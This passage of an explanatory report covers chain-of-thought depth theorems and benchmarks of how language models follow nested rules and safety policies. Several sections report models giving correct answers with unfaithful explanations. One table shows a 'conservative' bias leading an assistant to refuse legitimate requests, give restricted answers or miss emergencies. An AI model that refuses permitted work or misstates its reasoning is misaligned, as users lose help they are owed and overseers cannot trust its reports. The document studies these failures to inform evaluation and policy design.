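$$\lambda\,(s - \mathbf{1}) \cdot \alpha_j = -\lambda \times (\text{number of conditions of row } j \text{ not yet met}),$$

where $\lambda$ is a large number. A row scores zero if all its conditions hold, and otherwise $-\lambda$ or less. Attention therefore spreads almost evenly over the rows that apply and ignores the others.

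The head averages the conclusions of those rows and multiplies the average by a constant (8 is large enough here). The layer adds the product to $s$, and the small network then turns values of at least 2/3 into 1 and values of at most 1/3 into 0. The model writes the output as a new row of facts. The first two rounds go as follows.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established at the start | 1110000 | 1111000 |
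| Rows that apply | Rule 1, facts | Rules 1 and 2, facts, row from round 1 |
| Average of their conclusions | ½ ½ ½ ½ 0 0 0 | ½ ½ ½ ½ ¼ 0 0 |
| Times 8, plus the starting list | 5 5 5 4 0 0 0 | 5 5 5 5 2 0 0 |
| Row that the model writes | 1111000 | 1111100 |
| New conclusion | The user is a minor | Restricted mode is on |

The third round adds "consent required" and the fourth "decline". Extra prohibitions would add rows to the input but no rounds.

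Xue and colleagues' model writes a whole list of statements at once, whereas a chatbot would need several words for each conclusion. The model also works only up to a maximum input length chosen in advance, because $\lambda$ and the other constant have to be larger for longer inputs.

It can't cancel a conclusion either, so the emergency exception needs a workaround. The designer could add "no emergency" to the conditions of rule 4 and supply it as a fact. If the assistant has to infer whether there is an emergency, it must finish that inference before applying rule 4. This order is possible under the more general theorems, since circuits can contain NOT gates and evaluating rules in stages still takes only polynomial time.

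### The minimum number of steps

Written tokens take time and money, so developers want models to write fewer. Researchers have proved few lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought, as *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) points out. The most precise ones assume hard attention, a simplification in which each attention head reads exactly one position.

Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026), in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, found the minimum number of tokens that a one-layer model with hard attention must write to complete a series of lookups. The prompt is a list of $n$ numbers between 1 and $n$. The model reads the first number, goes to that position in the list, reads the number there, and so on for $t$ lookups. This is a rule chain with one condition per rule. If the list is long enough, the model needs exactly $t$ written tokens, including the answer, however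 many attention heads it has. With one head, any list of more than $2t$ numbers is long enough, so three tokens are too few for four lookups in a list of nine.

The proof for a single head uses an opponent who fills in the list while the model reads it. Each token can reveal only one entry, and the opponent always chooses a number that has not appeared before. After $t-1$ tokens, at least one link in the chain is still undecided, so the opponent can complete the list in a way that makes the model's answer wrong. The exact count does not apply to models with more layers, because they can make several lookups between written tokens.

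Suppose each message in a conversation either flips restricted mode or leaves it alone. The final setting depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even, a problem called parity. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a hard-attention transformer with any fixed number of layers to solve parity, the number of tokens it writes must grow in proportion to the length of the input.

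The proof fixes part of the input so that every attention head attends to that part. Each token the model writes then depends on only a few of the remaining positions. If the chain is too short, some of those positions don't affect any of its tokens. Changing the input at one of these positions reverses the correct answer but doesn't change the model's answer.

For branching rules with one condition each, the minimum number of tokens is proportional to $|E| \log |V|$, where $|E|$ is the number of rules and $|V|$ the number of statements. This is roughly the length of the rule list in binary. A model can match this bound by writing out all the one-step conclusions, then all the two-step conclusions, and so on. The hard cases in the proof encode parity problems, and their chains get longer as the rule list grows. So the bound does not mean that a five-step chain in a large rulebook takes thousands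 of tokens.

Models can skip some steps. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of up to 500 bits, using chains that kept only every second running result, every third, or fewer. The models still succeeded when the chains kept about one result in three. Skipping steps this way shortens the chain by a constant factor, but its length still grows with the input.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that if a chain raises accuracy above the best a single pass can achieve, its later tokens must depend on earlier ones, and longer inputs require more of these dependent steps. In experiments on problems like the shell game, small transformers with a chain were right at every input length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Open reasoning models also fell back to the baseline without their chains, and chains of limited length helped them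 less as the problem grew. The theorem does not require the chain to be readable or to describe the model's reasoning faithfully.

### Filler tokens

Dots between a question and its answer can help a model, as the experiments with DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 showed, but they do not add serial steps. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) explain the benefit with a construction in which each dot stands for a gate or a wire in a circuit. One transformer layer copies the gates' outputs onto the wires, and the next computes the gates that the wires lead to. Each level of the circuit takes two layers, so a 32-layer model can evaluate 16 levels. Adding dots allows more gates on each level, but the number of levels stays at 16.

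The developer can supply all the dots in advance, so the model can process them in a single pass. It can't do this with a written conclusion, because the previous pass has to produce the conclusion first.

A transformer stays within TC0 even with polynomially many dots, but polynomially many written steps let it solve every problem in P. Li and colleagues think this explains why, in an earlier experiment, models that wrote only dots did no better than models that answered directly.

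Evidence is mixed on whether filler dots help with parity. London and Kanade's two-layer models learned it with dots but apparently could not without them. Amiri and colleagues found that dots helped much less than real steps, even when there were far more dots than input tokens. They also proved that, with hard attention, no polynomial number of dots is enough. The two theories are compatible because ordinary attention can count by averaging over many positions, while hard attention cannot. Neither theory establishes how well dots work for trained models.

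### One long chain or many short ones?

A developer can run a model several times and take a majority vote instead of letting it write for longer. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, compared the two approaches on a problem with two separate networks. The model has to say which of two possible endpoints is in the same network as a given starting point. For a safety policy, the question might be whether a clause eventually leads to "decline" or to "answer".

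A single chain of thought of polynomial length can solve every case, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than guessing, unless TC0 contains all of L. A TC0 circuit can simulate each short chain, and counting the votes adds only a constant number of layers, so the whole procedure is still in TC0.

For chains of intermediate length, Mirtaheri and colleagues assumed that each written step looks up the neighbours of one point. If the two networks are plain paths of length ten with shuffled labels, nine lookups are always enough. With four or fewer lookups, accuracy is exactly 50 percent. They also tested reasoning models on such paths and found that voting didn't help when the chains were shorter than a minimum length.

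Forks in the network widen the gap. Suppose a path has ten forks in a row, each with a short route of three steps and a long route of six that meet again at the next fork. The shortest path is 30 steps, but the model can't tell in advance which routes are short. As the number of forks grows, a single chain with a budget somewhat above 60 lookups per ten forks almost always succeeds. With a budget somewhat below 45 per ten forks, a chain's advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially with the number of forks, and a vote would need exponentially many chains to make up for it.

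The assumption about lookups is plausible but unproven for real transformers. Still, experiments with small models trained on forked networks and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern: shortening the chain of thought slightly could require many more samples. Running five quick compliance checks against a safety policy and taking a majority vote may catch occasional slips, but it does not give the checker more reasoning depth.

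### What the theorems leave out

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal make this point about their own results.

Training can succeed when the data includes every step. Xue and colleagues found that small transformers could learn forward chaining accurately if they were at least as wide as the construction requires, while narrower ones often struggled. Li and colleagues trained transformers on three problems that probably require serial work, including the shuffles of five items. They compared models that wrote out the intermediate results with models that had the same results as training targets but could not read them back. The models that wrote out the steps did better on all three problems, so the advantage did not come only from extra training information. These models were counted as correct only if they predicted every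 token of a correct chain, which is a slightly stricter test than checking only the final answer.

Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies this kind of training on a chain-following task that a one-layer transformer can solve by writing out steps. Several strategies earn a high reward, from following the chain directly to taking long detours. According to the paper's full title, training leads to reasoning "Only With the Right Data".

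The constructions also assume that the model carries out every step correctly. In Xue and colleagues' design, a false conclusion is never removed from the list, and every later round builds on it. An assistant that wrongly recorded an emergency in the second round would still rely on that conclusion in the tenth.

A real model also has to decide when to stop writing. Most of the theorems fix the number of written tokens in advance, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, so they don't address this problem. If the health assistant stops after three rounds, it has established that the question requires consent but not that it should decline, so it may give the student the dose. If it reaches "decline" but stops before working out that the number of tablets is an overdose, it may turn away someone in an emergency.

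## How far can reasoning models follow a formal chain of rules?

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer, fall well short of the unlimited rule depth that written steps allow in theory. In a test published in October 2026, most scored close to chance beyond a rule depth of 10. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, stayed accurate up to about depth 16. The deeper problems also had many more rules and much longer texts, so depth only partly explains the failures.

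### Logic programs with a known answer

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) introduces the test, called PROLONG. It has 2,400 problems in Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a list of facts and rules. The model has to decide whether a given statement follows from those facts and rules. All the rules are Horn rules without loops, and only one rule leads to each conclusion, so a model never has to abandon one rule and try another.

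The paper rewrites one of its problems as a company's access policy. Capital letters stand for any employee (E) or system (S).

| Rule in Prolog | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `may_access(E, S) :- approved(S, E), trained(E).` | Access requires approval and security training |
| `approved(S, E) :- authorized_system(S), verified(E).` | Approval requires an authorised system and a verified employee |
| `verified(E) :- background_checked(E).` | A background check is enough for verification |
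| `background_checked(E) :- identity_confirmed(E).` | A confirmed identity counts as a background check |

According to the facts, the HR portal is an authorised system, and Alice has a confirmed identity and security training. Alice may therefore use the portal, and the proof has a depth of four. The researchers change one fact to create a problem with the opposite answer. If Bob's identity were confirmed instead of Alice's, it would be impossible to prove that Alice has access.

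The benchmark uses meaningless names and shuffles the rules and facts. It has 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, each with one provable and one unprovable question, so guessing scores 50 percent. The proof needs every rule in the program. Most rules have several conditions, many of which need derivations of their own, so the proofs are trees rather than the simple chains Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe. A typical program has 9 rules at depth 4, 95 at depth 10 and about 2,400 at depth 22, where the text is 62,000 tokens long. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest program in half a second.

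### Where accuracy falls

The eight models came out between February and April 2026: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and three smaller Qwen models. All were nearly perfect on shallow problems. GPT-5.5 began to decline after depth 16 and scored 67 percent at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as GPT-5.5 through depth 12, but dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and scored close to chance at depth 22. The other six declined earlier. DeepSeek and the three Qwen models averaged 98 percent at depth 4, 84 percent at depth 8 and 70 percent at depth 10.

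Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim reported a worse result in an earlier version of the study, *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, in which all eight models they tested eventually performed no better than chance.

Writing too little is a likelier problem for some models than running out of context, since the texts fit easily into even the smallest context window, which holds 256,000 tokens. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek averaged fewer than 20,000 output tokens at every depth, of the 64,000 allowed. At depth 22, that is about eight tokens per rule, barely enough to write down each conclusion once. The theorems on written steps require the reasoning to grow with the problem, and in these models it hardly grew. The two Qwen3.5 models wrote more as the problems got deeper, but often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10.

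### Right answers for the wrong reasons

As the problems got deeper, several models answered "unprovable" more often, although half the statements were provable. This tendency was strong beyond depth 10 in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek and Kimi, and milder in GPT-5.5. At depth 22, DeepSeek answered "unprovable" for 97 of the 100 provable statements and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. Its high score on unprovable statements is therefore almost no evidence that it can recognise them.

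The written reasoning supports this interpretation. Each unprovable problem is missing one fact, and a model that followed the rules correctly would name it. Al-Negheimish and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to check the explanations at depth 22, and verified a tenth of its judgements by hand. The results for GPT-5.5's own 84 correct "unprovable" answers were as follows.

| Explanation | Answers |
|---|---|
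| Names the fact that is actually missing | 34 |
| Blames something that the program does support | 21 |
| Vague or incomplete | 15 |
| No reasoning, only the answer | 14 |

Only 40 percent of GPT-5.5's explanations named the right fact. OpenAI releases only summaries of the model's reasoning, so this count may miss some correct derivations. DeepSeek, whose full reasoning is public, named the missing fact in only 11 percent of its correct rejections. When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a statement, it typically started the proof correctly and then claimed that a fact in the prompt was missing.

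On much shorter tasks, models also get right answers without following the rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, gave Qwen3-32B a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked it to list every intermediate state. With five-digit numbers, it got 90 of 100 sums right but listed the states correctly for only 24 of those. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 sums right.

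A correct refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model applied the policy correctly. A developer also has to check the intermediate conclusions to know whether the model follows a chain of rules.

### Rule depth and text length

In the main PROLONG test, rule depth and text length are almost perfectly correlated (0.97). To separate them, Al-Negheimish and colleagues generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about conclusions at different depths within the same text. In the access policy, this would mean asking whether Alice is verified (depth 2) as well as whether she may use the portal (depth 4). The table gives the average accuracy of DeepSeek and the three Qwen models.

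| Rule depth | Text length in the original test | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy with about 2,600 tokens at every depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 tokens | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

Text length and reasoning depth both affect accuracy. At depth zero, where the model only has to find a fact, the longer text reduced accuracy from 99 to 86 percent. Increasing the depth to 10 within the same text reduced it further, to 68 percent.

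In a regression on the shared-text results, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 42 percent for each standard deviation increase in text length (on a logarithmic scale) and by about 30 percent for each standard deviation increase in rule depth, which is about 3.4 levels. The corresponding changes in log-odds were −0.54 and −0.36. For the same four models in the original test, the changes were −1.48 for length and −0.15 for depth, and the effect of depth was not statistically significant. The original test doesn't reliably separate the two effects because length and depth are so closely correlated in it.

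Even when questions share the same text, deeper ones require more rule applications, so the coefficient for depth also includes the effect of those extra applications.

Published safety rules are a few steps deep and sit in long documents, so they resemble the shared-text test more than the original one. At depth 4, the models' average accuracy was 98 percent with a short text and 77 percent with a text of 2,600 tokens, which is short for a rulebook by current standards. The average includes a model with only 4 billion parameters, so the best models would probably do better.

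### What if every step fails at the same rate?

The simplest explanation for the decline is accumulating mistakes. If a model gets each of $k$ steps right with an independent probability $p$, and guesses once it has made a mistake, its accuracy on a yes/no question is

$$p^k + \frac{1-p^k}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p^k}{2}.$$

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, proved an upper bound on accuracy that takes this form if a model that has made an error still has a 50% chance of reaching the right answer by luck. Based on such bounds and on experiments with GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, they argued that transformers may be inherently limited on long multi-step problems.

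If each level of depth counts as one step, GPT-5.5's 67 percent accuracy at depth 20 gives $p^{20} = 0.34$, so $p$ is about 0.947. The formula predicts 90 percent accuracy at depth 4, 79 percent at depth 10 and 71 percent at depth 16. These predictions are much too low, since GPT-5.5 was nearly perfect on shallow problems and still highly accurate at depth 16.

One reason is that a proof has many more steps than levels. If each of the roughly 1,820 rules at depth 20 counts as a step, $p$ rises to 0.9994, or about one mistake in 1,700 rules. The predictions become 97 percent at depth 10 and 84 percent at depth 16, closer to the observed results.

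The averages for the four open models allow a more exact test. Both versions of the formula in this table match the result at depth 10.

| Rule depth | Typical number of rules | Actual accuracy | Predicted, one step per level | Predicted, one step per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 99% | 92% | 99% |
| 4 | 9 | 98% | 84% | 96% |
| 6 | 23 | 90% | 79% | 90% |
| 8 | 51 | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 10 | 95 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

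The number of rules predicts model performance far better than the number of levels does. This doesn't prove that the number of rules is the cause, because the text also gets longer as rules are added.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested this on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and multiplying long numbers, with about 200,000 prompts. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with written reasoning. A constant, independent error rate did not fit the results. In their alternative, small inaccuracies in attention add up over the text, and the model writes a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

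$$1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $r$ measures the noise. If accuracy is 50 percent at length 20, this curve gives 94 percent at length 10, while independent errors would give 71 percent. The full formula fitted almost every combination of model and task, with one complete failure: Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It fitted that model too once the prompt prescribed a method.

Accumulated noise can make accuracy hold steady and then drop in models that write out their steps, so this pattern is weaker evidence of a limit set by the number of layers than it might seem.

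Finally, a model can correct an error or reach the right value despite a wrong step, but the simple formula assumes that any mistake makes the final answer wrong. In Dziri and colleagues' experiments on multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82 percent of the correct final answers followed written work with at least one error.

### From five steps to thousands

Earlier tests of deduction used much shallower proofs. RuleTaker, by Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), established the format of asking questions about a set of facts and rules. ProofWriter (2021) and ProntoQA (2023) included proofs of up to five steps, and models of the time did worse as the proofs got deeper.

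*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) tested models on rule sets up to depth 11, and GPT-5 answered every question correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93 percent when the rules used ordinary words such as "kind" and "generous", but about 65 percent when random characters replaced them. Some models handle the same logic less well when the terms are unfamiliar, which could make them less reliable at applying policies that define their own technical terms.

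In other tests, models have completed hundreds or thousands of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word and asked them to add up the numbers for a list of words. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words in a single answer with at least 80 percent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters failed beyond about six words. Sinha and colleagues point out that the task is in theory parallelizable. A model can add the numbers in any order, but it must follow the steps of a rule chain in sequence.

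The researchers also gave models one word per turn and asked for a running total without written reasoning. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but more than half its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell. When they put wrong totals earlier in the conversation, models made more new mistakes, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. An assistant that answers without reasoning may therefore be more likely to misapply a rule if it has already done so in the same conversation.

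*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a strictly sequential task, computing an MD5 hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, while the model had to carry four long numbers from call to call. On one provider's servers, 21 of 105 runs gave the correct result, 13 gave a wrong one, and 71 never finished, some because the researchers aborted them. If each call had an independent 99 percent chance of success, about 14 percent of runs would succeed. But the errors were clearly not independent, since seven long runs skipped exactly the same eight rounds of the calculation. The model also needed to see its earlier reasoning on every turn, and success collapsed when the software removed it.

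The longest chain lengths reported for small models are the least informative, because they come from a test that a model could pass without reading the rules. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open models on chains of up to 128 single-condition rules, and 14 scored at least 95 percent at the full length. But the correct answer was always "True". When the researchers added a premise that contradicted the chain, the seven models without written reasoning almost always still answered "True". The nine reasoning models gave the expected answer, "Indeterminate", between 8 and 73 percent of the time. Some of these errors may be due to the prompt, which did not explain that contradictory rules called for "Indeterminate".

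Tests of models newer than GPT-5.5 are harder to compare. *AbductionBench* (2026) includes GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it tests abduction, which means finding the best explanation for an observation. On short inputs, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 79 percent of problems correctly when its reasoning had two steps and 53 percent when it had eight. Harder problems probably led the model to write more, so this does not show that longer reasoning caused the errors. PROLONG's figures for spring 2026 are the better guide to rule chains, although the newest models may perform better than those figures.

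### When "unprovable" means yes

PROLONG's average scores don't show whether a model makes more errors on provable or unprovable statements. On a balanced test, a model that answers "unprovable" whenever it can't work out the answer scores the same as one that guesses. If GPT-5.5 had always defaulted to "unprovable" in this way at depth 20, its 67 percent average would have combined 100 percent on unprovable statements with 34 percent on provable ones, but its actual bias was milder.

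Al-Negheimish and colleagues call this tendency a "conservative" bias, but whether it makes the model err on the side of safety depends on what the policy requires the model to prove.

| What the model has to prove | Result if it wrongly answers "unprovable" |
|---|---|
| The user may have this information | The assistant refuses a legitimate request |
| The assistant must decline | The assistant gives a restricted answer |
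| The reply violates the policy | A guardrail lets the violation through |
| There is an emergency | The assistant refuses to help someone in danger |

If the health assistant lost track of its first four rules and concluded that it didn't need to refuse, it would give a student the dose. The company could reverse the rule so that the assistant answers dosing questions only if it can establish that the user is an adult or has a guardian's consent. The same mistake would then cause an unnecessary refusal, which is usually less harmful.

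This does not work for the emergency exception, because refusing by default is dangerous if the model misses the emergency. A simple precaution would be to include a poison helpline number in every refusal of a dosing question, so that this part of the answer doesn't depend on any proof.

Developers also cannot assume that a model will tend to answer "unprovable" when it can't work out the answer. PROLONG's prompt instructed models to return 0 if they could not prove the statement, which may have encouraged that answer. In Islam and colleagues' contradiction test, the models tended to answer "True". A company would have to test which way its model errs on its own policy, using equal numbers of cases where the rule applies and where it doesn't.

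## Do models fail on nested policies written in ordinary language?

Models often fail on nested policies written in ordinary language, but they also fail on policies with no nesting. In one large test, the best models of spring 2026 made at least one mistake on more than 40 percent of policies whose rules were unrelated. Exceptions, conflicts between instructions and unfamiliar terms also make policies harder to follow. Longer chains of rules probably do too, but no test in ordinary language has isolated that effect.

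### Policies with independent rules

The test is SafePyramid, the guardrail benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which pairs each conversation with three policies of increasing difficulty.

At the first level, the rules are independent, and the conversation determines the outcome of about half of them. The rest are distractors, which concern the same topic but never apply. The second level keeps these rules and adds exceptions and conditional requirements. The third level expresses the same kind of policy in the vocabulary of an invented framework, so a checker has to learn the terms from the prompt and can't rely on familiar ideas about safety.

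An answer is exact only if it lists every violated rule and no others.

| | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules per policy | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Violated rules per conversation | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Tokens, with the conversation | 1,600 | 2,800 | 4,300 |
| GPT-5.5, exact answers | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, exact answers | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
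| Grok 4.3, exact answers | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |

Exact scoring understates how accurately the models judge individual rules. If GPT-5.5 had the same independent chance of judging each of the 16 first-level rules correctly, a score of 54 percent would mean it judged each rule with about 96 percent accuracy. The answer key also contains errors. Three language models set the labels by majority vote, and human experts agreed with the labels on over 90 percent of the samples they reviewed. Each policy has 16 labels, so if one label in fifty were wrong, more than a quarter of the answer keys would contain at least one error.

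Even so, the limit on layers can't explain the first-level failures. These rules have a depth of one, and all ten general-purpose models ran at their highest reasoning setting, so they could write out intermediate steps. Most of the errors came from misreading the conversation. GPT-5.5 sometimes thought the chatbot endorsed a claim that it had only reported or denied. Models also matched a keyword in a rule to the same word in the conversation without checking whether the rule covered that situation.

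### What exceptions add

The second level adds little rule depth, since a case with an exception is only about two steps deep.

GPT-5.5's fall from 54.0 to 35.3 percent could be due to the number of rules rather than that extra step. The second-level policies have almost 80 percent more rules, and each one is another chance to make a mistake. If GPT-5.5 kept its first-level accuracy of 96 percent per rule, it would get about 33 percent of the second-level policies exactly right, slightly less than it did. By the same calculation, four of the other nine models did at least as well as predicted and five did worse, including Grok 4.3, which scored 19 percent against a prediction of 32.

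This comparison is rough because the rules differ in difficulty and the distractors cause few errors. Still, the errors shift towards exceptions at the second level. Typically, a model relies on one phrase that seems to trigger an exception and fails to account for other parts of the conversation that rule it out. It then wrongly waives the original rule or reports a violation of the exception.

Zhang and colleagues also had models judge one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered for them. A program then combined the yes-or-no answers into a list of violations.

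| Exact answers | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B is an open OpenAI model that checks conversations against a developer's own policy. Its exact score on second-level policies rose from 2 to 42 percent. On a measure that also accepts near misses, its average over the three levels rose from 23.6 to 52.4 percent. GPT-5.5 gained 16 points on the second level, where it did slightly better than on the first. Exceptions seem to cause only modest difficulty once someone has placed them next to the rules they modify.

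That help matters, because working out which exceptions belong to which rule is part of the task. The method also takes a lot of computation, since an average second-level policy needs about 29 separate judgements. It isn't always better, and GPT-5.5 scored lower with it on the first level. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the scores leave out refusals, and GPT-5.5 refused 7.9 percent of cases with the whole policy but only 2.1 percent with single rules.

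Judging rules separately did not help GPT-5.5 at the third level. All ten models also scored lower there than their first-level results and the number of rules would predict. Invented terms therefore seem to lower scores by themselves. They may add some depth, since a model has to connect each term to its definition before applying the rule, but they also make the text longer and remove the everyday meanings that models rely on.

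### More rules, more mistakes

The SafePyramid calculation assumes that a model's accuracy on each rule stays the same however many rules there are. That assumption was far from true in *Prompt Design at Scale*, where Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 independent rules. The rules covered things like the closing sentence, the number of paragraphs, and words to include or avoid, and a program checked all of them.

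| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5, essays with no violation | Predicted from its result with 10 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 94% |
| 20 | 75% | 88% |
| 40 | 24% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 60% |

The other four models also dropped to between 0 and 2 percent by 80 rules. Formatting the list as bullet points, plain text, prose or a table did not prevent this, and neither did moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message.

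Adding rules evidently made the models worse at following each one. The decline is more striking because the five hardest rules were present from the start, so the added ones were easier on average. However, writing an essay under 80 rules differs somewhat from checking a conversation against them. Each required or forbidden word restricts what the model can write in the rest of the essay, whereas a guardrail can check the rules one at a time.

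A longer list of rules also makes the prompt longer. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, separated the two with a task in which the model rewrites a meaningless text, replacing certain words with others. Each replacement is one rule, and a program checks every place where it applies. The number of rules, the length of the text and the share of words to replace can therefore vary independently.

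GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle 37 or 38 rules of the form "replace this word with that one" while getting 95 percent of the replacements right. When every word needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19. These rules never interact, so rule depth doesn't explain the limit. Newer models can probably handle more rules, but most safety rules are harder to apply than word replacements.

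Text length alone reduced accuracy much less in a second experiment by Eliav. The models had to find single facts in an invented encyclopedia, and all five got 98 to 100 percent right at lengths up to about 64,000 tokens. Errors became common only at 128,000 tokens or more, which is far longer than most policies. However, the facts were easy to look up because each question used a unique name. In PROLONG, the test with logic programs, weaker models had more trouble finding a fact when the text was only 2,600 tokens long.

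### Twelve levels of authority

Instructions can also contradict one another. OpenAI's Model Spec has five levels of authority for settling conflicts, but a coding assistant may receive instructions from its developer, several configuration files, a tool description and a user, each with a different level of authority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. Each instruction is labeled with a number, and when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the lowest number.

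In the programming tasks, the instructions concern style. An instruction with rank 7 might call for two-space indents, one with rank 3 for four-space indents, and one with rank 9 for tabs. The model should follow the rank 3 instruction and use four spaces. It passes only if its program works and follows every winning instruction.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 percent of all tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 percent. The researchers estimate from human checks of the benchmark that at least 80 percent should be achievable.

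A model with twelve levels of authority only has to find the lowest number in each group of conflicting instructions. It can compare them all in parallel, so the rule depth is less than twelve. OpenAI's recursive chain of command has a greater rule depth.

To isolate the effect of conflict, the team at Johns Hopkins made three versions of the programming tasks. The first had 6 levels and no conflicts, the second had 8 levels and 4 conflicts, and the third had 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts. The number of winning instructions stayed the same, so the finished program had to meet the same number of requirements in each version. Accuracy still fell by 7 to 24 percentage points between the easiest and hardest versions, depending on the model. The total number of instructions also rose, so having more to read may explain some of the drop.

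The models were sensitive to details that should make no difference. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ranks with scores, where the highest number wins, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the programming tasks dropped by 8.4 points. They then changed the scores by up to three points without altering their order. For five of the six models, 8 to 17 percent of tasks switched between pass and fail, although some of these may be ordinary variation between runs.

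GPT-5.4 passed 15.5 percent of the programming tasks with reasoning switched off and 60.9 percent at high effort. This suggests that the model is much worse at resolving the conflicts when it can't write out its reasoning, even though the conflicts are shallow.

### Chains of rules in everyday scenarios

*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing rule chains in ordinary language. It started with simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to articles, contracts and book summaries. A language model then made them more complicated in five rounds, for example by adding conditions, negations, exceptions and priorities. The finished rules average 71 words.

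Each of the 96 scenarios requires five of these rules, which the model has to find in a pool of 200 totaling about 14,000 words. Applying some rules depends on conclusions from earlier ones. The researchers switched off reasoning modes where they could, but the models could still explain their steps in the answer. Another language model then graded each answer on a 100-point scale, with separate items for the final answer, the use of each rule, the handling of exceptions and the order of the steps.

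GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 53.83 points, on scenarios whose five rules all came from the same kind of source. When the sources were mixed, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 50.27.

Scores fell as chains got longer. The 11 models averaged 68.1 points at a depth of two, 40.0 at three and 31.2 at four. Yu and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between each feature of a scenario and the scenario's average score.

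| Feature of the scenario | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | −0.29 |
| Dependency load (rule steps that need an earlier conclusion) | −0.22 |
| Branching (conclusions that feed several later steps) | −0.01 |

Depth accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in how the scenarios rank, a weaker correlation than the averages suggest. A likely reason is that few scenarios had a depth of two, since the instructions for generating them called for several dependent steps.

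The grading may also exaggerate the effect of depth. Of the 100 points, 28 are for following the expected chain and stating correct intermediate conclusions. Each item is all or nothing, so a longer chain makes it easier to lose those points even if the final answer is right. The models earned only 14 percent of the points for following the chain. They also did poorly on the final answer, earning 36 percent, so incomplete explanations don't fully account for the low scores.

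Automatic grading can be unreliable. Kutomanov cites a test with ten simultaneous instructions in which a judge model passed 66 percent of answers, while a program passed 21 percent. RuleWeaver's grades correlated well with those of human reviewers, but that supports the ranking of answers more than the exact scores.

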